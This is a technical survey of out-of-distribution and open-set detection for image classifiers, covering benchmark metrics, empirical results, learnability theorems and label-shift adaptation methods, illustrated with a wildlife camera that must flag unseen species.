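Two detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently in use. Suppose two detectors for a wildlife camera should accept deer and foxes and reject badgers. The first scores the 10% of deer and foxes that are blurred below every badger, and the rest above every badger. Its AUROC is 0.90. Accepting 95% of the deer and foxes means accepting half of the blurred ones and therefore every badger, so its FPR@95 is 100%. The second scores the 10% of badgers that are in deep shadow above every deer and fox, and the rest below. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but its FPR@95 is 10%.

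Researchers also define FPR@95 in two ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the current version of the OpenOOD tests, treats unknown inputs as the positives, so its FPR@95 is the share of known inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. This definition reverses the order of the two camera detectors. The one that fails on blurred deer gets 10%, and the one that fails on shadowed badgers gets 100%.

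AUROC and FPR@95 do not depend on how common unknown inputs are, but the share of accepted inputs that are unknown and the share of alarms that are false both do. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of known and 60% of unknown inputs, and 100 of 1,000 pictures show animals of unseen classes. It accepts 855 known and 60 unknown pictures, so about 7% of the accepted pictures are unknown. It raises an alarm for the other 85, of which 45, or about 53%, are known pictures and therefore false alarms. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of unknown inputs.

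| Inputs that are unknown | Accepted inputs that are unknown | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 93% |
| 10% | 7% | 53% |
| 50% | 39% | 11% |

Without a detector, 10% of the accepted pictures in the middle row would be unknown. The detector reduces this to 7%, but it also rejects one in twenty pictures of deer or foxes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious it is to miss a badger and how long a ranger needs to check an alarm.

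### Near and far unknowns

Detectors find some unknowns much more easily than others. Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods on near unknowns, which are hard to tell from the known classes, and far unknowns, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near unknowns are other pictures of objects, and the far ones are digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say what is near to them in meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets of unknowns by how hard they were to detect. The gap between near and far on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of the grouping.

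The table gives AUROCs for methods from the previous section and for ASH, a 2023 method that removes most of a network's late activations and computes a score such as energy from the rest. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results come from residual networks of different sizes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
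| OpenMax | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ARPL | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.763 | 0.855 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |

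No method scores best on every dataset. ASH has the best ImageNet scores in the table but the worst CIFAR-10 scores. On ImageNet, it beats the 2016 baseline, maximum softmax probability, by 10.5 points on far unknowns but only 2.2 on near ones.

If the scores of known and unknown inputs both follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 accepts about 74% of unknowns when its threshold is set to accept 95% of knowns (its FPR@95). An AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to an FPR@95 of 60%, and ASH's 0.957 on far unknowns to about 22%. Real scores do not follow such neat curves, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a user would experience. More recent results are of the same order. For example, the 2026 method in *Sparsity as a Key* accepted 41% of unknowns.

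Zhang and colleagues also corrected several problems that had inflated earlier results. Some researchers had tuned their detectors on the test images. Resizing had left visible artefacts in some popular test sets, which made their images trivially easy to detect. In the previous version of OpenOOD, the outliers available for training shared classes with the unknowns in the test, so a method trained on those outliers was learning to recognise some of the supposedly unknown classes. The new version removes this overlap. It still lets developers tune on a small sample of unknowns, which someone deploying a detector may not have. For ImageNet, that sample comes from the same image collection as one of the far test sets.

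### The link with ordinary accuracy

A more accurate classifier is often better at detecting unseen classes, even if it wasn't designed to detect them. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a plain classifier and two versions of ARPL on small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for unseen ones. They then compared many network architectures on ImageNet, using 1,000 unseen classes close to the known ones in ImageNet's tree of categories and 1,000 distant ones. The correlation was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Among residual networks alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

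This link changes how to interpret a decade of claimed improvements, because much of the apparent advantage of specialised methods came from better training. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unseen classes, the published AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was 0.577, against 0.782 for ARPL with generated unknowns. Vaze and colleagues raised the softmax score's AUROC to 0.827 by training the network for longer, with more varied copies of the images and with target probabilities slightly below 1 for the correct class. Switching to the maximum logit added only 0.003. With the same training, ARPL reached 0.825, and the two methods' averages over six benchmarks differed by 0.03 percentage points. Papers often left out accuracy on the known classes, so readers could not see how much of the improvement came from training.

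Vaze and colleagues suggest that calibration may explain the correlation. A perfectly calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Better classifiers may be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a more reliable sign that a prediction is wrong. But calibration concerns inputs from the known classes. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on deer and foxes and still label a badger as a fox with full confidence, so calibration explains at most part of the correlation.

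In the same study, the number of unseen classes mattered much less than their similarity to the known classes. Raising the number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by about 0.6 points, while replacing distant classes with close ones lowered it by 5 to 6 points. Openness is calculated only from the number of classes, so it doesn't reflect the larger effect. In fine-grained classification of bird species, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883 on easy unseen species and 0.793 on hard ones.

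The correlation does not hold for every change in training. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with labels blended to match. On CIFAR-10, Mixup raised accuracy slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the maximum logit's average AUROC on six outside datasets fell from 0.944 to 0.866. The AUROC barely changed on tests that split classes within a dataset or between similar datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that blending lowers the network's largest activations, which need to be large on known inputs for the maximum logit and energy scores to work well.

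On large datasets, Wang and colleagues report that more accurate networks tend to be worse at detecting unknown classes. This need not contradict the earlier ImageNet result from Vaze and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues compared training methods, while Vaze and colleagues compared architectures. Accuracy is a reasonable guide to detection when choosing among ordinarily trained networks of one family, but a poor one when the training method changes.

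Outlier exposure is the clearest example of a method that did well on small tests but less well on large ones. On the six outside datasets for CIFAR-10, it averaged an AUROC of 0.986 with the maximum logit, compared with 0.944 for plain training. Wang and colleagues then tested it on ImageNet and on fine-grained collections of birds, cars and aircraft, using either scene photographs or a large collection of web photographs as outliers.

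| Training | ImageNet, easy / hard | Birds, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, maximum logit | 0.803 / 0.751 | 0.883 / 0.793 |
| ARPL with generated unknowns | 0.799 / 0.746 | 0.835 / 0.755 |
| Outlier exposure, scenes | 0.824 / 0.756 | 0.792 / 0.738 |
| Outlier exposure, web photographs | 0.794 / 0.726 | 0.752 / 0.703 |

The scene photographs helped slightly on ImageNet but lowered the score on easy bird species by 9 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier success largely to the training outliers being close, in feature space, to the unknowns in the small tests. It is much harder to collect outliers that cover everything ImageNet leaves out.

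### Do detectors answer the right question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to detecting unknown classes with scores from a classifier trained only on known ones. Scores based on softmax or logits measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to choose, and scores based on distance measure how unusual the input's features are. Neither measures whether the input comes from a class that training did not cover, which is what the user wants to know. A better formula for the score cannot fix this, because training only on known classes doesn't require the classifier to learn what distinguishes them from unseen ones.

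In their simplest test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures of cats, trucks and airplanes classified 95% of test pictures correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

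Three classes are very few, so larger tests matter more. Li and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on several sets of unknowns, including *ImageNet-OOD* (2023). That benchmark takes its images from the larger ImageNet collection, using only classes that do not overlap in meaning with the 1,000 known ones. Its images therefore differ from the known ones mainly in content and much less in source.

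Li and colleagues tested whether the features contained enough information to separate known from unknown images by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labeled examples of both. A real detector never gets such labels. The researchers treat the oracle's error on new images, measured as one minus its AUROC, as irreducible. This error was above 5% on *ImageNet-OOD* even for ViT-G/14, the largest of the DINOv2 models (general image networks trained on a huge collection of unlabeled pictures). "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, since the oracle can only draw flat boundaries, and a score with curved ones might in principle do better on the same features.

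A second source of error, larger for many networks, was irrelevant features. The features may record that a badger has stripes, but a distance computed over all of them also reflects lighting, pose and background. When Li and colleagues limited the Mahalanobis method to the number of main directions of variation that worked best for a given set of unknowns, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. Nobody can choose this number in advance, because it depends on the unknowns. On one Transformer, the directions that helped most with *ImageNet-OOD* worsened the detection of textures and of plants and animals from iNaturalist.

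Logit scores were too low for some known images and too high for some unknown ones. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug, and the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. The scores separated these multi-object pictures from *ImageNet-OOD* with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped patterns as about known images. Over 14 networks and three sets of unknowns, the average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and above 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy, so the accepted share of 60% in the earlier example is realistic. The large DINOv2 model did better, but with the maximum logit it still accepted 45% of *ImageNet-OOD* and 34% of textures.

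One of their tests supports the objection less well. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. Those pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so only the source is new, not the classes. A user who wants the model to work on captions would want it to accept them.

Li and colleagues extend the argument to several proposed remedies. Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about a network's parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as the known data grow, and in their experiment the detector became worse with more data, although new classes had not become any less likely. Modelling the density of known inputs fails for a different reason. Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 for known inputs and 2 for unknown ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A perfect model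 of the known density ranks inputs by how close they are to 0, so it wrongly gives −2 and 2 the same score. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the mean far below 0 ranks inputs by how low they are, and its AUROC is about 0.92. The best ranking depends on where the unknown inputs are, which the known data can't show.

### How far the objection reaches

A detector's score can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly what the user cares about. On far unknowns, ASH's AUROC of 0.957 is good enough to catch many inputs that plainly don't belong, such as a picture of a wall sent to an animal classifier. This mismatch between the score and what the user cares about is the strongest objection for near unknowns, where published results are poor.

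The oracle results also leave more room for improvement than the paper's title suggests. If the features of a large pretrained network allow an AUROC close to 0.95 on *ImageNet-OOD*, they contain most of the necessary information, and existing scores fail to use it. Li and colleagues concede that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, but add that detection of near unknowns improves very slowly with size.

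Part of the gain from pretraining arises because the pretraining data includes the supposedly unknown classes. Some of the best networks in the comparison by Li and colleagues had been pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, which contains the classes in *ImageNet-OOD*. Their AUROC rose sharply, while their ordinary accuracy barely changed. Vaze and colleagues noticed the same problem with a vision Transformer. This is no problem for the camera's owner, because a network pretrained on images of badgers, under any label, may well separate them from foxes. But the score then gives little evidence of how well the network detects animals that the pretraining data did not contain.

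Developers can sometimes sample the unknowns they expect. The rangers, for example, could train a background class on pictures of hikers, farm dogs and badgers. Li and colleagues accept this solution if the examples represent what the system will encounter. To test its limits, they used a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. The solution suits a fixed camera much better than a self-driving car, whose unknowns are different each time.

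### Accepting drifted inputs while rejecting new ones

Lowering a detector's threshold helps it accept known animals photographed in snow, but also makes it accept more unknown animals, such as badgers. Suppose that the scores of the detector that accepts 95% of known and 60% of unknown animals follow the bell curves described above, and that winter snow lowers the scores of deer and foxes by one standard deviation but leaves those of badgers unchanged. If the rangers keep the summer threshold, the detector accepts only 74% of deer and foxes. With 100 badgers among 1,000 pictures, false alarms rise from 45 to about 233. If the rangers instead lower the threshold until the detector again accepts 95% of deer and foxes, it also accepts about 89% of the badgers.

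Published tests differ on whether a detector should flag the snowy deer. Zhang and colleagues added "full-spectrum" tests, in which the known inputs include corrupted ImageNet pictures, drawings and other renditions of known classes, and a newly collected sample. A good detector has to accept all of these, which they report is a significant challenge for every current approach. Wang and colleagues used the same corrupted pictures and renditions but gave credit for flagging them. With the maximum logit on a plainly trained network, the AUROC was 0.867 for renditions of known classes, against 0.803 for easy new classes and 0.751 for hard ones. The detector was therefore better at flagging renditions of familiar objects than photographs of unfamiliar ones, and the full-spectrum tests would count those flagged renditions as errors.

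Training can make the conflict worse. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure, it got better at detecting most kinds of unknown, but its accuracy fell by over 10% on pictures of the known classes that came from other sources or had added corruption. Outlier exposure teaches a network to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images, which also makes it unsure about familiar objects that look unusual. An ordinary test might not reveal this loss, since Zhang and colleagues measured a drop of only 0.4 points on standard CIFAR-10 pictures with the same method.

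Data augmentation has the opposite effect, because it trains the network to keep the same label when an image's appearance changes. Zhang and colleagues found that several kinds of augmentation improved detection in both the standard and the full-spectrum tests. On ImageNet, AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of an image, raised ASH's AUROC on near unknowns from 0.782 to 0.822 and ordinary accuracy by 1.5 points. Augmentation is therefore a safer first step than outlier exposure for a system whose inputs will drift, though some kinds of augmentation lowered the scores.

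No threshold on a single score can fully separate altered pictures of known classes from pictures of new classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* compared the scores that several detectors gave to butterflies, digits and altered CIFAR-10 pictures. AUROC against ordinary pictures stayed high, but the groups' scores overlapped too much to tell reliably which group an input came from. If a deer picture with added snow and a badger picture both score 0.4, any rule that uses only the score has to treat them alike. The paper's own method, DISC, adds noise to an input, uses a generative model to remove it, and records several kinds of discrepancy at different noise levels. It aims to identify the type of change as well as detect it, so that a system can clean up a corrupted picture but set aside a new kind of animal.

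Most of these tests use a fixed collection of altered images. *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) studies both problems over time. The known classes stay the same, but their appearance changes from one period to the next, and inputs from unseen classes arrive throughout. The system uses a frozen CLIP model and sets its rejection threshold on training data from the first period only. It then keeps that threshold and adapts the score in each period by recomputing what a typical member of each class looks like and adjusting two weights that combine the parts of the score. Training penalises both differences between the scores of clean and corrupted versions of an image and changes between periods in the share of known data that passes the threshold.

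Naiknaware and Sekeh report that the method clearly outperforms detectors that assume a static world. Unlike those detectors, however, it needs labelled examples of the known classes from every period and a caption for every test image. For the camera, someone would have to label deer and foxes again each winter before the system could tell a known animal in snow from an unknown one, such as a badger. The use of captions is also questionable, because the method lowers an input's score when its caption matches a known class. This is meant to catch unknown images with misleading descriptions, but a correct caption such as "a deer in the snow" also lowers the score of a real deer.

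## When can unseen classes be detected with a guarantee?

A benchmark score measures a detector's performance on the unknown classes in that benchmark. Someone deploying the detector would prefer a guarantee that also covers classes nobody thought to test. Such guarantees exist, but each relies on assumptions about where the unknown inputs lie. How strong these assumptions must be depends on whether the learner has only labelled images of known classes or also unlabelled images from where the detector will be used.

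### Learning from known classes alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe the inputs in use as a mixture:

p_use(x) = (1 − π) · p_known(x) + π · p_unknown(x),

where π is the share of unknown inputs. The training data come from p_known alone, so they contain no information about π or p_unknown. From a fixed family of rules, such as all networks of one architecture, the learner picks one that assigns each input to a known class or to "unknown". The rule's risk is its average loss over the mixture.

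Detection is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest risk that any rule in the family achieves. The same number of examples must suffice for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration. In two-class supervised learning, a family with finite VC dimension meets this standard for every distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that detection has no such distribution-free result.

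Two imaginary worlds show the difficulty. In both, one in ten pictures of deer and foxes shows only a low, dark shape, and half of the pictures the system receives after deployment are of badgers. In world A every badger picture also shows only such a shape, while in world B none does. The training pictures contain only deer and foxes, so they look the same in both worlds.

The learner has to either accept or reject low, dark shapes. Rejecting them causes errors on 5% of all pictures in either world. Accepting them causes no errors in world B, but in world A it means accepting every badger, which is 50% of all pictures. Rejecting is therefore 5 points worse than the best rule in world B, and accepting is 45 points worse than the best rule in world A. Choosing at random, with a nine-in-ten chance of rejecting, only reduces the worst-case gap to 4.5 points. More training pictures don't help,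 because they come from the same distribution in both worlds.

The best rule can change even if badgers look the same in both worlds. Suppose that badgers look as they do in world A but make up only 1% of the pictures. Accepting the dark shapes is now wrong on 1% of pictures, while rejecting them is wrong on 9.9%, so the best rule accepts them. The right decision therefore depends on π, which cannot be determined from the training data.

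Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy. For every π, the lowest achievable risk must equal (1 − π) times the lowest achievable error on known inputs plus π times the lowest achievable error on unknown ones. In other words, the family must contain rules that come as close as desired to the lowest error on both kinds of input at once. Overlap between known and unknown inputs can make this impossible. Without restrictions on the distributions, detection is not learnable for any family that can divide inputs into accepted and rejected in at least two ways.

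AUROC doesn't depend on π, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for it. Their proof uses worlds in which the unknowns lie in different places, so the best ranking of the same inputs differs from world to world.

### When known and unknown inputs never overlap

Detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown inputs do not overlap. A family of rules with finite VC dimension cannot divide every finite set of inputs in every possible way. For some arrangements without overlap, therefore, no rule in the family separates known from unknown inputs perfectly, and the best compromise again depends on π. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable for such a family if, for each input, the family contains a rule that rejects it, and if there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept.

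Their positive result concerns fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. It covers networks with an explicit "unknown" output and networks that apply a threshold to the maximum softmax probability, ODIN's version of it or the energy score. When known and unknown data don't overlap, detection is learnable with some architecture if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, the training data eventually include every known input that has a noticeable probability, and the learner can reject the rest. A large enough network can represent any such set of accepted inputs. If there are infinitely many inputs, the impossibility result applies because a network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension.

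Digital pictures form a finite set, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per channel. No training set covers more than a tiny fraction of these, so the theorem gives the camera's developers no usable guarantee.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that detection can fail in the infinite case even without overlap and with every possible rule allowed. Their counterexample uses a family of rules, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The family has a VC dimension of only 1, but no finite sample of known numbers is enough to identify the one to reject. The example refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a family learnable in the ordinary sense is also learnable for detection if it contains a perfect rule.

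Garov and Chaudhuri also show that for every learner, there is a world without overlap in which its expected risk is at least π(1 − π). If 20% of inputs are unknown (π = 0.2), this lower bound is 16%, while a detector that never rejects anything has a risk of 20%.

### Letting the sample size depend on the distribution

The definition used by Fang and colleagues requires a single sample size that works for every distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability and introduce a weaker, non-uniform version, in which the learner may keep collecting examples until it has enough, and the number needed can depend on the distribution. Several negative results become positive under the weaker definition.

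Suppose that unknown inputs always lie more than a distance τ from every possible known input, and that the learner knows τ. Any input within τ of a training example must then be known, so a learner that accepts exactly these inputs never accepts an unknown one. It will reject some known inputs, but it can measure what share it rejects by testing fresh known examples, and it keeps collecting training data until that share is small enough.

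For example, suppose the camera's software uses only shoulder height, and every unseen species differs by more than 5 cm from every deer and fox. If all deer and foxes are between 35 and 110 cm tall, 15 intervals of 5 cm cover them. The software can reject a deer or fox only if no training animal fell into the same interval. An interval that holds a share p of the known animals adds at most p(1 − p)^n to the expected share of known animals wrongly rejected, where n is the number of training animals. That product never exceeds 1/(2.718n). With 1,000 training animals, the expected share is at most 15/2,718, or about 0.6%, however the heights are distributed.

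This guarantee is uniform only because the range of heights is limited. If the range were unlimited, the known animals could be spread thinly over any number of intervals, and no single sample size would be enough for every distribution. Some sample size would still be enough for each distribution, which is all that non-uniform learnability requires.

The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. Ten measurements, each divided into 15 intervals, give about 577 billion cells, and bringing the bound below 1% takes some 20 trillion training animals by the same calculation. Real features cluster far more than this worst case assumes, so fewer animals may be enough, but the guarantee then depends largely on the clustering.

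Fang and colleagues had already shown that nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best possible result when such a gap exists and the input space is closed and bounded. They left open the case where unknown inputs lie close to known ones. Garov and Chaudhuri give a partial answer by replacing the gap with a smoothness assumption, that a density changes by at most C · r^γ over a distance r, for known constants C and γ. If the density of unknown inputs is smooth in this sense and there is no overlap, that density is zero at every known input and at most C · r^γ within a distance r of one. Few unknown inputs are then close to known ones, so a learner that accepts a small enough region around each training example accepts hardly any of them. If the density of known inputs is smooth instead, known inputs become rarer towards the unknown ones, and the learner can accept only the regions where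 it estimates a high density. Both versions give non-uniform learnability, which becomes uniform if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size.

Assuming that the set of known inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, is less helpful. A learner can then safely accept everything that lies between training examples, but with two or more features, almost all known inputs might lie on the edge of the set. For example, new points on a circle fall outside any polygon drawn through the old ones. Requiring the known inputs to have a density rules this out, but gives only non-uniform learnability. The camera's classes, taken together, also aren't convex. A learner that accepted every height between the shortest fox and the tallest deer would accept a 58 cm wolf cub, which is taller than any fox and shorter than any deer in the training set.

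Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. This is plausible for far unknowns, such as digits shown to an animal classifier, but much less so for near unknowns, such as dogs shown to a network trained only on cats, trucks and airplanes. Developers cannot check this with known data, because they cannot observe the gap or the smoothness of the unknowns until some unknowns arrive.

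### Adding unlabelled pictures from the place of use

Once badgers start walking past the camera, the rangers have a batch of unlabelled pictures that includes some badgers. The learner can then look for whatever the batch contains besides deer and foxes.

The simplest version is **positive-unlabelled learning**. The learner has labelled examples of one class, the positives, and an unlabelled mixture of positives and everything else. It has to estimate the share of positives in the mixture and learn to identify them. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) extends this to several known classes. In this setting, called **open-set label shift**, the known classes undergo label shift and one new class may appear.

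Ignoring the new class distorts the estimates for the old ones. Take the classifier that calls 90% of deer and 20% of foxes "deer", and suppose that the animals in use are 16% deer, 64% foxes and 20% badgers. The classifier calls half of the badgers "deer". The share of pictures it calls "deer" is then

0.9 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 37.2%.

Assuming there are only two species, the rangers solve 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.372 and estimate that 24.6% of the animals are deer. Deer actually make up 16% of all animals, or 20% of the deer and foxes. The rangers can't detect the error from the calculation, because 24.6% is a possible answer.

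If the learner knew the true shares of deer and foxes, it could work out what badgers look like by subtraction:

p(x|new) = ( p_target(x) − Σ p_target(j) · p_source(x|j) ) / p_target(new), summed over the known classes j.

For the answer "deer", this gives (0.372 − 0.144 − 0.128) / 0.20 = 0.5, which is the true rate at which the classifier calls badgers "deer". By Bayes' rule, the chance that a picture called "deer" shows a badger is then 0.5 × 0.20 / 0.372, or about 27%. The remaining problem is to find each animal's share of the pictures. One equation is not enough to find the shares, since a mixture of 10% deer, 50% foxes and 40% badgers would also produce 37.2% if the classifier called 45.5% of badgers "deer".

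Garg and colleagues first identify a condition that is necessary when every class occurs in use, which they call weak positivity. There must be some set of inputs where the new class never appears and where the known classes differ enough for the learner to calculate their shares. They prove that this is not sufficient. Some invented figures for how large the animal appears in the picture show why:

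| Size in the picture | Deer in training | Foxes in training | All pictures in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60% | 20% | 42.4% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 24.0% |
| Small | 10% | 50% | 33.6% |

The last column fits 16% deer, 64% foxes and 20% badgers if all the badgers appear large. It fits 66% deer, 14% foxes and 20% badgers equally well if they all appear small. In each case, two sizes have no badgers, and the learner could work out the shares of deer and foxes from those two sizes if it knew which they were. The data don't show which they are.

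**Strong positivity** resolves this by requiring that each known class has some inputs that belong to it alone. Only deer have antlers, for instance, and of the three species only foxes have a long tail with a white tip. Everywhere else, the target contains at least as many inputs as the deer contribute, so

p_target(deer) = the smallest value of p_target(x) / p_source(x|deer) over all x.

If 30% of training deer show antlers and 4.8% of pictures in use do, the ratio is 4.8/30, or 16%. Less distinctive features give higher ratios. For example, if the classifier answers "deer" for 90% of training deer and 37.2% of pictures in use, the ratio is 41%. Nobody has to specify in advance that antlers identify deer, because the learner can search for the feature with the smallest ratio. If 25% of training foxes show the white-tipped tail and 16% of pictures in use do, foxes make up 64%. With deer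 at 16%, that leaves 20% for badgers.

**Separability**, an alternative condition, allows deer and foxes to resemble each other as long as their overall patterns differ, but no badger may look like either. Pictures that could not have come from the source then show badgers, and the learner can set them aside. The classifier labels 34% of the remaining 80% "deer", and the two-species method uses this figure to calculate the correct share of deer among the known animals, 20%. Either condition is enough to determine all the shares, given unlimited data. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a condition between the necessary one and these sufficient ones would also be enough.

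One method is to solve a positive-unlabelled problem for each known class and give the new class the remaining share, but with limited data the errors add up. With 20 known classes, overestimating each share by one percentage point makes the estimate for the new class 20 points too low. Garg and colleagues' method, PULSE, uses these estimates only for the ratio between known classes, which is 20 to 80 for deer and foxes. It resamples the training data to match that ratio. The target data is then a mixture of the resampled data and the new class, which leaves a single positive-unlabelled problem.

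PULSE finds its equivalent of antlers in the classifier's scores. It looks for pictures with such a high score for one class that nearly all of them belong to it. If these groups are pure, the total error in the estimated shares is at most a constant times

√(k³ log(4k/δ) / n) + √(k² log(4k/δ) / m),

with k known classes, n labelled source examples, m unlabelled target examples and a failure probability of δ. Leaving the logarithms aside, going from 2 to 20 known classes requires 1,000 times as many labelled examples and 100 times as many unlabelled ones for the same bound.

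PULSE combines two models to classify a picture. Suppose the original classifier, corrected for the new frequencies, assigns the picture a 37% probability of deer and 63% of fox. If the second model assigns a 50% probability that the animal is of a known species, the final probabilities are 18% deer, 32% fox and 50% badger.

Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets of images, text and biological or medical data. On CIFAR-10, it classified 86.1% of target examples correctly, against 83.6% for solving the separate problems and 70.4% for the best general method of open-set adaptation. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the corresponding figures were 63.4%, 36.3% and 47.3%. They created the shifts by dividing existing classes at random, so the look of each known class stayed the same. The new class was also large, making up between 22% and 64% of the target. These results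 support the method where its assumptions hold, but give little indication of how well it would detect a much rarer new class, such as badgers in 2% of the pictures.

Sometimes every class is known, but a combination of class and background is new. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, study data with two labels and two backgrounds, where the source lacks one of the four combinations. For example, the training pictures might show deer on grass, deer in snow and foxes on grass, but no foxes in snow. Ying and colleagues assume that each combination looks the same in source and target, and that the background of every picture is recorded. The snowy target pictures then contain both deer and foxes, but the learner has snowy examples only of deer, so classifying these pictures is a form of positive-unlabelled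 problem. They derive the correct probabilities from the shares of the four combinations, which they estimate by matching distributions. They also warn that methods that only make source and target features look alike can align the missing group with a visible one, which in this example would mean classifying foxes in snow as deer.

### When the known classes drift as well

Open-set label shift assumes that known animals keep the same appearance. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, drop this assumption. They use **background shift** to mean any change in the distribution of the known classes, whether in their frequencies, their appearance or both. They prove that strong positivity is then not enough for a guarantee. For any algorithm, some distributions satisfy strong positivity and allow a perfect classifier, yet give the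 algorithm an expected error of at least 50%.

Another pair of worlds shows how this can happen. Half of the animals in the new batch are white and half are silver, and neither colour occurs in the training pictures. In the first world, the white ones are foxes in winter coats and the silver ones are a new species. In the second, it is the other way round. Deer still have antlers in the training data and foxes still have their distinctive tails, so strong positivity holds in both worlds. The two worlds also have identical labelled and unlabelled pictures, so any algorithm behaves the same way in both, and its average error over the two is at least 50%.

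Chaudhari and colleagues therefore make a stronger assumption with two parts. Some classifier in the family must separate the new class from the known ones perfectly, and every input from a known class that occurs in use must also be possible in the source. White foxes may become much more common, but they must have had some chance of appearing in the training data. Anything that occurs in use and could not have come from the source must be new, so unlimited data would identify the new class. The second part is the same overlap that importance weighting needs. If the camera was trained only on summer pictures, a deer in snow violates this requirement, and a method that relies on it could report the deer as a new species.

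A common approach is to train a **domain discriminator**, a classifier that tells source inputs from target inputs, and to treat the inputs it most confidently assigns to the target as new. With limited data, the discriminator may learn the background shift instead of the new class. Suppose the source and target each have 1,000 pictures. Snow appears in 50 source pictures and 600 target pictures, while badgers, the new class, appear in only 20 target pictures. Using snow to identify target pictures classifies 1,550 of the 2,000 correctly, while using badgers classifies only 1,020 correctly.

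Chaudhari and colleagues' method, **CoLOR**, instead looks for a rule that flags as many target inputs as possible while flagging almost no source inputs. In their experiments, the limit was 1% of held-out source data. The snow rule exceeds this limit because it flags 5% of the source pictures, while the badger rule flags none. If snow appeared in only 5 of the 1,000 source pictures, the snow rule would also meet the limit, and it would flag far more of the target than the badger rule. Some overlap is therefore not enough in practice, and the changed backgrounds must have been reasonably common in training.

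Since the new class's share of the target data is unknown, CoLOR trains several outputs at once, each for a different candidate share. Each output is trained to avoid flagging source data while flagging at least its candidate share of the target data. CoLOR then keeps the output that flags the most target data without exceeding the limit on flagged source data. All the outputs use the same features as the classifier for the known classes, so CoLOR doesn't have to train a separate network for each candidate.

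Chaudhari and colleagues prove that CoLOR outperforms the domain discriminator in a simplified setting with one known class, Gaussian data, and linear models that have more parameters than training examples. Under conditions that include a small new class and a background shift much stronger than the new class's signal, the discriminator has an AUROC below 0.5 and CoLOR has one above 0.9, with high probability. If the source and target samples are the same size, the new class must make up less than 0.2% of the target. The theorem explains how a discriminator can fail, but it does not cover deep networks or the larger new classes in the experiments.

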